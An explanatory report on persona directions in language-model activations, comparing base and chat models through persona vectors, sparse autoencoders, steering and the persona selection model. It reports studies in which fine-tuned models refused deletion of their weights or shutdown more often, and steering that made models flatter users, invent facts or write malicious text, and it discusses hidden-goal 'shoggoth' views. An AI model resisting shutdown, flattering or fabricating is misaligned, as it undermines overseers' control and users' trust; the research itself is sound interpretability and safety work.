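# Persona directions in activation space and the comparison of base and chat models

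## What are base models, chat models and directions in activation space?

A large language model internally represents text as long lists of numbers, one list for each word or part of a word. A persona direction is a pattern in those numbers that is associated with a character or a way of behaving, such as a helpful assistant, a pirate, malice or flattery. Researchers find these patterns, measure how strongly each one is present while a model writes, and add or subtract them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

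They also compare two versions of the same network. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, and it can continue a text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further into a *chat model*, which answers as one assistant. Comparing the two models' activations is a way to find out how much of the assistant's character the further training creates and how much it draws from what the base model could already represent. Most of the measurements come from open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download.

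### From text prediction to an assistant

Pretraining starts with random parameters and a very large collection of web pages, books, code and forum threads, split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, −log p(the token that actually came next), which has no term for behaving like an assistant.

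Predicting text well requires much more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of multiplication. They also show a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. The literature calls characters like these, which a model can produce in text, *personas*.

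When asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a chat model answers that it is Canberra. If a base model is given only that line, a likely continuation is another question, such as one about the capital of Canada, because the line often appears in quizzes on the web. The rest of a forum post would also be a plausible continuation.

A base model can behave somewhat like a chat model. If the input is laid out as a dialogue between a person and an assistant, the most probable continuation of the assistant's part is an answer, and a base model will often supply one. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. This method leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged, so a rough assistant is available before any further training. The open question is what that training adds.

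That later training is called *post-training*, and it usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the assistant's answers in example dialogues, with special markers showing whose turn it is. The loss is the same as before, but usually only the assistant's tokens count towards it.

*Preference optimisation* works from pairs of answers to one prompt, of which a person or another model preferred one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

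loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the rejected one. π gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ gives its probability under a copy frozen before this stage. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one does.

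In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers and receives a score for each from a separate system, such as a second network trained on human preferences or a program that checks a sum or runs the code. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, so it cannot reward a behaviour that never appears in the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning does not have this limit, because developers can write examples of any behaviour they choose.

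### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, stacks of a few dozen layers. For each token the network carries a vector of d numbers from layer to layer, the *residual stream*; d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both take the current vector, compute an update and add it:

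new vector = old vector + update

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The *activations* discussed in this report are the values in the stream at each layer.

Since everything enters the stream by addition, something an early layer wrote can still be there many layers later, and an experimenter can add a vector in the same way the network does. But a direction found at one layer may not be the right one at another. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) followed concepts through an 18-layer model. The directions were far more stable from layer to layer than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the concept remained strong.

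A model represents a concept as a *linear direction* if one fixed vector has two properties. How far an activation extends along the vector measures how much of the concept the activation contains, and adding more of the vector makes the model's output express more of the concept. A vector can have only one of these properties. For example, it may track cruelty reliably without influencing what the model writes next.

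Work on activation directions mostly uses four operations. The *difference of means* finds a direction by averaging the activations from texts that show a trait and subtracting the average from texts that show its opposite. The *projection* of an activation h on a vector v is h·v/‖v‖, where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖v‖ is the length of v. *Cosine similarity*, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), compares two vectors by angle alone, and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Steering* replaces h with h + αv while the model generates text, where α sets the strength of the change.

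### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an invented model with d = 2, and eight invented activations from its answers, four cruel and four kind.

| Cruel answers | Projection | Kind answers | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3.2 | (0, −2) | −1.6 |
| (5, 3) | 5.4 | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (3, 2) | 3.4 | (1, −3) | −1.8 |
| (4, 2) | 4.0 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |
| **Mean (4, 2)** | **4.0** | **Mean (1, −2)** | **−1.0** |

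The difference of the means is v = (4, 2) − (1, −2) = (3, 4), which has length 5. The table lists the projections along v, and the two groups do not overlap.

Suppose a new answer has the activation (3, 1). Its projection is (3·3 + 1·4)/5 = 2.6, well on the cruel side of 1.5, the midpoint between the two means. Its cosine with v is 13/(√10 · 5), about 0.82. Adding v once moves the activation to (6, 5) and raises the projection to 7.6, higher than for any cruel answer in the table. Subtracting half of v instead gives (1.5, −1) and a projection of 0.1, inside the range of the kind answers. Neither change affects the component of the activation at right angles to v, which is why people hope that steering can change one trait without changing the rest of the answer.

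The method's weakness is that the difference of means picks up everything that separates the two sets. If the cruel answers were also shorter, v would point partly towards brevity, and the calculation wouldn't show it. The main skill in finding *persona vectors*, the directions for traits such as malice, is therefore building the two sets well.

When d is in the thousands, the cosine between two random directions is typically small, about 1/√d in size. If we rotate the coordinate axes so that the first axis lies along one direction, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square averages 1/d. For d = 4,096, the typical cosine is about 0.016 in size, so a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times as large and far above chance.

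A cosine similarity of 0.3 is still a modest overlap, since each direction accounts for only 9 percent (0.3²) of the other's squared length. The 1/√d baseline also applies only to vectors that are random in every dimension. Real activations lie mostly along a smaller number of directions, which alone can make two vectors computed from real text overlap by more than 1/√d.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

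A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent many more concepts than that. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, as Lindsey and colleagues state it, networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap a little.

This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Suppose twenty concepts are active, each with strength 1 and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. Measuring a twenty-first concept by projection then picks up interference of about √20/64, or 0.07, which has little effect on the measurement. With 4,000 active concepts, the interference would be about 1, as large as the signal being measured.

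A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few *latents* out of many thousands, each with its own direction. For one layer, the formulas of Lindsey and colleagues come down to three lines, where a is the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

The first line computes the strength fᵢ of every latent, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most latents are off. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions W_dec,i of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength. The loss penalises reconstruction error and the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖W_dec,i‖, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking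 all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. For example, the activation at a token in a rude reply about cooking might be 3.1 times the direction of a latent for insults plus 2.4 times the direction of a latent for recipes, plus a few other latents and some error. *Crosscoders* extend this method to two models at once.

SAEs don't require anyone to name a trait in advance, which is their main advantage over the difference of means. But someone has to work out afterwards what each latent represents, usually from the texts on which it is most active, and the label is a guess until a further test supports it. Good summary scores are weak evidence for these labels, because SAEs trained on networks with random weights can reach similar scores.

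Steering, which means injecting a latent into a model's activations, is a stronger test. Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, which found latents that were strongly active on human-written text showing sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm. When the researchers injected one of these latents, the assistant showed the matching behavior. Latents are harder to use day to day. Researchers at Anthropic observed in June 2026 that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or the choice of a particular word.

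### The 2026 dispute over neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP, which computes a single number per token. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. A common example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

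Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire helped to assemble that early evidence, but argued in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the field had misread it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) On this account, the seemingly unrelated things a neuron detects are mostly extensions of what it detected earlier. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

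*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Its triggers can still be quite mixed. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password cracker John the Ripper.

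Even if every neuron is legible, an explanation can be long because it has to cover so many of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They grant that some neurons are mixed. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need if the loss may rise by the same amount. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest needed 286,000.

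Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

If Cammarata is broadly right, there is much less reason to train dictionaries on MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. But persona directions and most of the model comparisons are found in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the stream even if they do not in the neurons, because the need for compression is much greater there. If so, SAEs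 are still useful on the stream.

Individual neurons could be an alternative to a dictionary. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so that vector is a kind of built-in steering vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They also compared a fine-tuned model with its base version neuron by neuron, without a dictionary. These results don't affect the difference of means, which requires only two sets of activations and no assumptions about neurons.

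## What would count as building a character, and what as selecting one?

Training changes a model's parameters, so any comparison of a base model with its chat model will show differences. It is harder to say which differences would show that training made a new character. Post-training counts as *selection* if it makes a persona the default using representations that the base model already had, and as *construction* if it creates representations that the base model lacked. The best-known account of how assistants get their character is closer to selection.

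### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named this account the persona selection model in February 2026. In their account, a language model learns a distribution over personas during pretraining. The distribution includes competing hypotheses about the character called the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example, an input with an answer, is then evidence that shifts weight toward hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer and away from those that predicted the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the details of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears. On this account, one can predict the chat model's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do.

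As a formula, the update is Bayes' rule:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives probability 0.2 to a helpful Assistant, 0.7 to a rude one and 0.1 to one who is pleasant in order to manipulate people. The helpful and manipulative Assistants would each give an angry user a patient answer with probability 0.8, and the rude one with probability 0.1. After one example of a patient answer, the probabilities of the three characters are 0.52, 0.23 and 0.26, and after two they are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32. The helpful Assistant stays exactly twice as probable as the manipulative one after any number of these examples, because both give these answers the same probability, and a character that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

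Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus (both 2022), Shanahan and colleagues (2023) and nostalgebraist (2025). The version that janus proposed and Shanahan developed is called the *simulator* view. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarises it as the view that a language model can run any character latent in its training data and has no particular identity of its own.

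The persona selection model also claims less than its name suggests. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training can add new capabilities. No character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, for example, so the model has to learn in post-training that the Assistant knows it. They also don't claim that the Assistant has to be one coherent persona. A prompt with many examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests can make it obey the next one, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys everything. The network can also stop playing a character altogether, as when a request to repeat one word many times ends in text that resembles pretraining data. It can play the character badly too, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. Finally, the Assistant's traits may not explain everything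 an AI assistant does.

The account is hard to refute because it allows for new capabilities. If a chat model does something that no character in the pretraining data could do, one can always describe the new skill as a fact the model has learned about the Assistant. Anthropic's short version of the account also places the refinements only "roughly within the space of existing personas", which allows for some construction.

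As *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis, post-training shapes the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and the assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. The word "selection" can also suggest a different process, in which training picks a finished character.

### What might lie behind the Assistant

Knowing the Assistant's character is enough to predict a chat model's behavior only if nothing else in the network pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end is the *masked shoggoth* view, named after a tentacled alien creature, in which the network has its own, possibly inscrutable, goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals in the output belong to the simulated characters rather than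 to the network itself.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a *router*, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn a version of Alice who lies. It could instead learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Users would then get misleading answers even though neither character lied.

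Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats but no chat formatting, continued the text with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, as a base model might well do. This is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, in which the network has coherent goals of its own, because it should show signs of those goals outside chats too.

The other observation points the opposite way. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a dialogue, in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote the result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50 percent. So post-training had changed what the network wrote even when it wasn't writing as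 the Assistant. A network with preferences of its own would behave like this, but so would a simulator in which the Assistant's traits had carried over into other text.

Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that the description is complete or that it will remain a good one as post-training grows.

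Marks and colleagues give two arguments for completeness. The first is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new, though the evidence they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch. The second argument is that a network can fit the post-training data by adapting one of the many goal-directed characters it can already model, which is probably easier than developing a separate kind of agency. They compare this with how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

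### Reinforcement learning and revisable selves

Neural networks can become goal-directed without any personas to draw on. Programs that started with random parameters and had no human games to imitate learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training would give language models more opportunity to develop this kind of agency. They add that post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the persona selection model did not seem to them to predict behaviour any less well.

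*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from what reinforcement learning rewards. An AI might seek reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits that depend on context, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and each of these motivations could produce behaviour that scores very well. If so, one can tell little from a high score about which motivation a model has, and the motivation need not resemble that of anyone in the pretraining data. Training might also distort the Assistant slightly at each step, until it no longer resembles any character the base model could play. There would then be no obvious point at which training stopped selecting a character and started building one.

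A different objection concerns the persona selection model's account of identity, in which the network weighs hypotheses about who the Assistant is. *On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether a language model might instead have something like a person's self-model, which shapes behaviour and is shaped by it. If so, the language model would keep revising the Assistant's identity.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, October 2026) shows how easily training can revise a model's self-concept. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B-it, on statements about what the word "I" refers to. (They call the starting models base models, but the two named here are already chat models.) Separate versions of each model learned that "I" refers to the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences. Hao and Ho trained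 each version on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to exclude any preference, intention, value judgement or claim about consciousness.

The training still changed the models' behaviour. When a maintainer proposed to delete the current weights, models trained to identify with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with the running process refused to end it 52 points more often, but refusals by the goal version rose only 8 points. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so this was not a general increase in self-protection. The weights version also approved its own shutdown in 74 percent of responses if an identical copy would take over, and in 18 percent if the replacement was an unrelated model.

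These results fit the idea of a revisable self-model, but the persona selection model can also explain them, because it treats plain statements about the Assistant as evidence about its character. Marks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a language model was trained on the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German without having seen an example. Separating the two accounts would require looking inside the models, and Hao and Ho measured only behaviour.

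A model's response to its own text provides some evidence that post-training changes more than the choice of character. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is low when a model is confident. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was more confident when reading its own answers than when reading answers from four other models, and its base model showed no such gap. In OLMo-3 32B, the gap first appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards enacting one, in which the network treats its outputs as its own actions.

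However, part of the mechanism is already present in the base model, where unsurprising input also makes the next prediction more confident. This relationship was similarly strong in base and chat models, but with chat formatting, confidence also rose after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) suggests that apparent self-recognition is really recognition of the Assistant. If that is right, a self-model and a favoured persona may be much the same thing.

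### Elicitation and creation

These accounts differ on what training adds. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) propose a criterion for behaviour that does not presuppose any of them. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training is *elicitation* if it changes the probabilities of behaviours inside that set, and *creation* if it changes the set itself.

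Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which chooses the answer distribution q that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

R is the reward, and p₀ is the base model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(q/p₀) over the new model's answers, and it grows as q moves away from p₀. The constant β sets the price of moving away. With the sign reversed, the expression has the form of free energy in physics, an energy term plus a term for entropy. The best possible q is

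q*(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with exp(R/β) in place of the likelihood.

Reweighting a model's existing answers can look like creating new ones. Suppose the base model has only two answers to a question, one good and one bad, and gives the good one once for every 10,000 times it gives the bad one. The good answer earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the good answer's odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises it to only about 1.5 percent of answers. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the good answer rises to 69 percent. A benchmark would then show a new ability, although the base model could already produce the answer.

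Ordinary sampling can also fail to reach a behaviour because it takes many steps, each unlikely to succeed. If a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it completes the task with probability 10⁻²⁰. A procedure that checks each step and keeps the successful ones needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all. Li and Liu call this *barrier-crossing discovery*. They count it as creation because the search changed what the model could reach, and without it the reward would have had no successes to reinforce.

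This is why the name of the algorithm doesn't tell us whether training created a capability or elicited one. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if the example answers come from a stronger model or from a search, since the loss does not depend on who wrote them. If a large β holds the model close to its starting point, reinforcement learning may only elicit a capability the model already has. To find out whether reinforcement learning itself made the difference, one should compare it with supervised fine-tuning on answers selected using the same reward.

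Li and Liu argue from theory, and they acknowledge that accessible support has no unique measure. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 samples, someone who draws a million can expect to see it, but someone who draws a hundred probably won't. The criterion also covers only what a model does. A model could learn a new behaviour by combining old representations, or develop a new representation for something it could already do.

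### Four possible changes inside the network

A base model probably has a direction for declining a request, because people in novels and forum threads often decline requests. Post-training could add a second, unrelated direction for the assistant's refusals. It could instead keep the old direction and move the default position, so that the assistant's average activation lies further along that direction. It could change the trigger, so that a dangerous question now activates the direction. Or it could make declining occur more consistently with another trait, such as apologising.

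Three measurements can help tell these changes apart. Steering transfer means adding a direction found in one model to the activations of the other. Cosine similarity compares the directions that the same method finds in each model. Both assume that the models share a coordinate system, which is reasonable because the chat model started from the base model's parameters. The third measurement comes from a crosscoder, which gives each latent one shared activation strength and a separate direction for each model. The norm, or length, of each direction indicates how much that model uses the latent. The predictions below follow from these definitions in the ideal case where only one change has occurred.

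| Change | Steering transfer | Cosine similarity | Crosscoder norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | Chat direction has no matching effect in the base model | Near chance | Near zero in the base model |
| New default position | Works both ways | High | Similar, or larger in the chat model |
| New trigger | Works both ways | High on texts that activate the direction in both models | Similar for old contexts; possibly near zero in the base model for new ones |
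| Stronger co-occurrence | Works, but the chat direction brings in some of the other trait | Somewhat lower | Similar, unless one latent covers both traits |

A researcher who compares only norms can mistake a new trigger for a new direction. Suppose both models have a direction for declining, but a dangerous question activates it only in the chat model. A shared latent has the same strength in both models, so using it here would wrongly add declining to the base model's reconstruction. The crosscoder can avoid this error with an extra latent for dangerous questions, whose direction in the base model has almost no length. That latent would seem to exist only in the chat model. But its direction in the chat model would be nearly parallel to the original direction for declining, and adding it to the base model's activations should make that model write refusals.

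When two traits occur together, a difference of means picks up both, and this affects cosine similarity. Let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors for declining and apologising. If the chat model's refusals contain half a unit of apology for each unit of declining, the difference of means is u + 0.5v. Its cosine with u is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, although neither u nor v has changed. With equal amounts of both traits, the cosine falls to 0.71.

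Strictly, post-training builds a character only when it adds a new direction. Giving an existing direction a new trigger doesn't meet that standard, though the network must still learn when to use the direction. Shifting the model's default along existing directions is the simplest case of selection. Changes in which traits occur together are harder to classify. Post-training might combine patience, caution and wide knowledge in proportions that no writer in the pretraining data had. Someone talking to the model would then meet a new character, even though all of its directions existed before post-training.

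Whether the base model already had the assistant character depends on how personas are arranged. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical study of how to count minds in language models, considers the possibility that persona space has discrete regions with natural boundaries. If it does, one can ask whether the assistant falls inside a region that the base model already had. If traits vary smoothly, without boundaries, one can only measure how far the assistant lies from the characters around it.

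## How are the directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy found?

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the difference-of-means method. Their pipeline needs only the name of a trait and a short description of it. They focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and ran further experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

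### From a description to a vector

The pipeline starts from a description of the trait. For example, evil is defined as clear, harmful intent toward others. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the description to write 40 questions and pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a chat model receives before the conversation starts. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it is an evil AI, and the other that it is a helpful AI. A typical question is how the model thinks animals should be treated. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused the pipeline with five pairs of prompts per trait and kept half of the questions to test the finished vector.

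The chat model then writes ten answers to each of the 20 questions under each prompt. With five prompts on each side, that makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 answers meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show its opposite.

Some answers won't follow the prompt, since a chat model may refuse to be evil. GPT-4.1-mini therefore scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which follows the same method, keeps answers to the positive prompts that score above 50 and answers to the negative prompts that score below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also discards answers that score below 50 for coherence.

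The last step is the subtraction. For trait t and layer ℓ, the persona vector is

v(t, ℓ) = mean of h_ℓ(x) over D⁺ − mean of h_ℓ(x) over D⁻

D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait and D⁻ is the set of answers that don't. h_ℓ(x) is the average activation at layer ℓ over all the tokens of answer x. Each answer has the same weight, regardless of length.

Because both sets answer the same questions, the subject matter largely cancels out, but the filter can upset this balance. If the model follows an evil prompt when the question is about business but refuses when it is about children, the evil set will have no answers about children. The other set still will, so the vector will point slightly away from that topic.

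The formula gives a different vector at every layer, and Chen and colleagues choose the layer where steering works best. Feng and colleagues tested how layer choice affects steering for ten personality traits at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding each vector once. The trait scores averaged 49.4 without steering, and 50.5, 53.0, 56.9, 71.4 and 56.7 with steering at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Carelessness scored 84.4 at layer 20 and no more than 17.5 at any of the other four layers.

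The best layer differs between models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that it was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that each trait's vectors change sharply at certain layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Average activations from answers to 1,000 general questions changed sharply at other layers, so the changes in the persona vectors seem to be specific to the traits.

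### Steering up and down

Chen and colleagues steered the model with each vector to test whether the vector influences its trait or only correlates with it. Anthropic reports that the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect in both directions. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and made one vector for each end of each dimension. These are some of the judge's scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the questions kept for testing:

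| Trait | Vector subtracted once | No steering | Vector added once | Vector added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same scores, so the pattern doesn't depend on one judge. Dependability already scores near the top of the scale, so it has little room to rise. Self-interest hardly rises even at double strength. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, though it is hard to be sure.

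The trait is defined as being competitive, skeptical and direct, which is hardly dangerous. A poor vector would also produce the same scores. If the model wrote few self-interested answers when prompted to, the average activations for those answers would represent the trait poorly.

On PersonalityBench, a separate set of about 90 situational questions per trait, steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 9.60 on average, while fine-tuning it on each trait scored 9.61. Prompting it with a model-written description of the trait scored 9.43, so steering did only slightly better than a good prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) built its Big Five vectors by averaging over many questionnaire items and characters, and found that explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode steering with these vectors.

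Steering can also make a model less capable. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits, then subtracted the vectors for those traits as the models generated text. This weakened the traits, but Anthropic notes that it could also lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Feng and colleagues saw almost no such loss. Accuracy on MMLU went from 0.71 to 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and stayed at 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, their system picks a steering strength for each prompt and picked values near zero on MMLU, so the test is only weak evidence about how much strong steering would harm performance. Their dialogue test is more informative because the system did steer the models in it. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered answers in 73 to 91 percent of comparisons overall, but in only 48 to 61 percent on depth and relevance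 of information.

### Predicting a trait before the answer

Persona vectors can also be used for monitoring. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired them with different questions. They then measured the projection onto the persona vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* reports that for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, a larger projection generally went with stronger expression of the trait in the answer.

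This could have failed, because the vector comes from averages over answers, while the test applies it to a token in the prompt. Its success would make sense if a persona is a state that lasts for many tokens and is already present when the answer begins.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the prompts openly encouraged or discouraged the trait. A projection that reflected only the instruction would still predict the answer whenever the model complied. It would be harder to predict that a model will ignore a prompt to be evil, or that it will start to flatter a user who never asked for flattery, and a warning would be most useful in those cases.

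### What the evil vector contains

A vector for a trait as broad as evil may be a sum of narrower vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extracted the evil, sycophancy and hallucination vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them with the 131,072 latents of a crosscoder trained on that model and Qwen3-8B.

The latent closest to the evil vector (cosine 0.354) responds to text about torture, sexual violence and sadism. The next closest latents respond to manipulation and exploitation (0.305), prompts that try to get around safety measures (0.268), dramatic monologues (0.267), fraud (0.264) and the boundaries between speakers in role-play (0.257). An automated method wrote these labels, so they are guesses.

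The best match among 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.08, so these overlaps are far above chance, though none is large. The sadism latent accounts for about 13 percent of the evil vector's squared length (0.354²). The ten closest latents would together account for 73 percent if they were at right angles to one another, but the true share is probably lower because several concern violence or coercion and are likely to overlap.

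The pipeline gets its evil answers by telling a model to play an evil AI, and the resulting vector seems to include some role-play as well as evil. The monologue latent is also among the ten closest to the hallucination vector, and Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that it may represent role-play in general. The sycophancy vector also includes more than sycophancy. Its closest latent, at 0.380, responds to first-person, emotional language associated with narcissism, and another of the ten responds to an assistant's greetings and offers of help.

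Jiralerspong and Bricken also rebuilt the vectors inside Qwen3-8B. For each Llama vector, they took the shared latents that matched it best and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving the closest matches the most weight. The rebuilt evil vector made Qwen write manipulative, predatory answers, while the original had made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic. So a mixture of narrower latents is enough to produce malice, although the evidence is sample answers rather than scores. A collection of evil answers with more fraud and less torture would therefore give a somewhat different evil vector.

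### An audit of 53 traits

An automatic pipeline can cover many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits to map how they are arranged. In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues used it on 53 traits to find out which a chat model shows by default, which steering can bring out, and which resist it.

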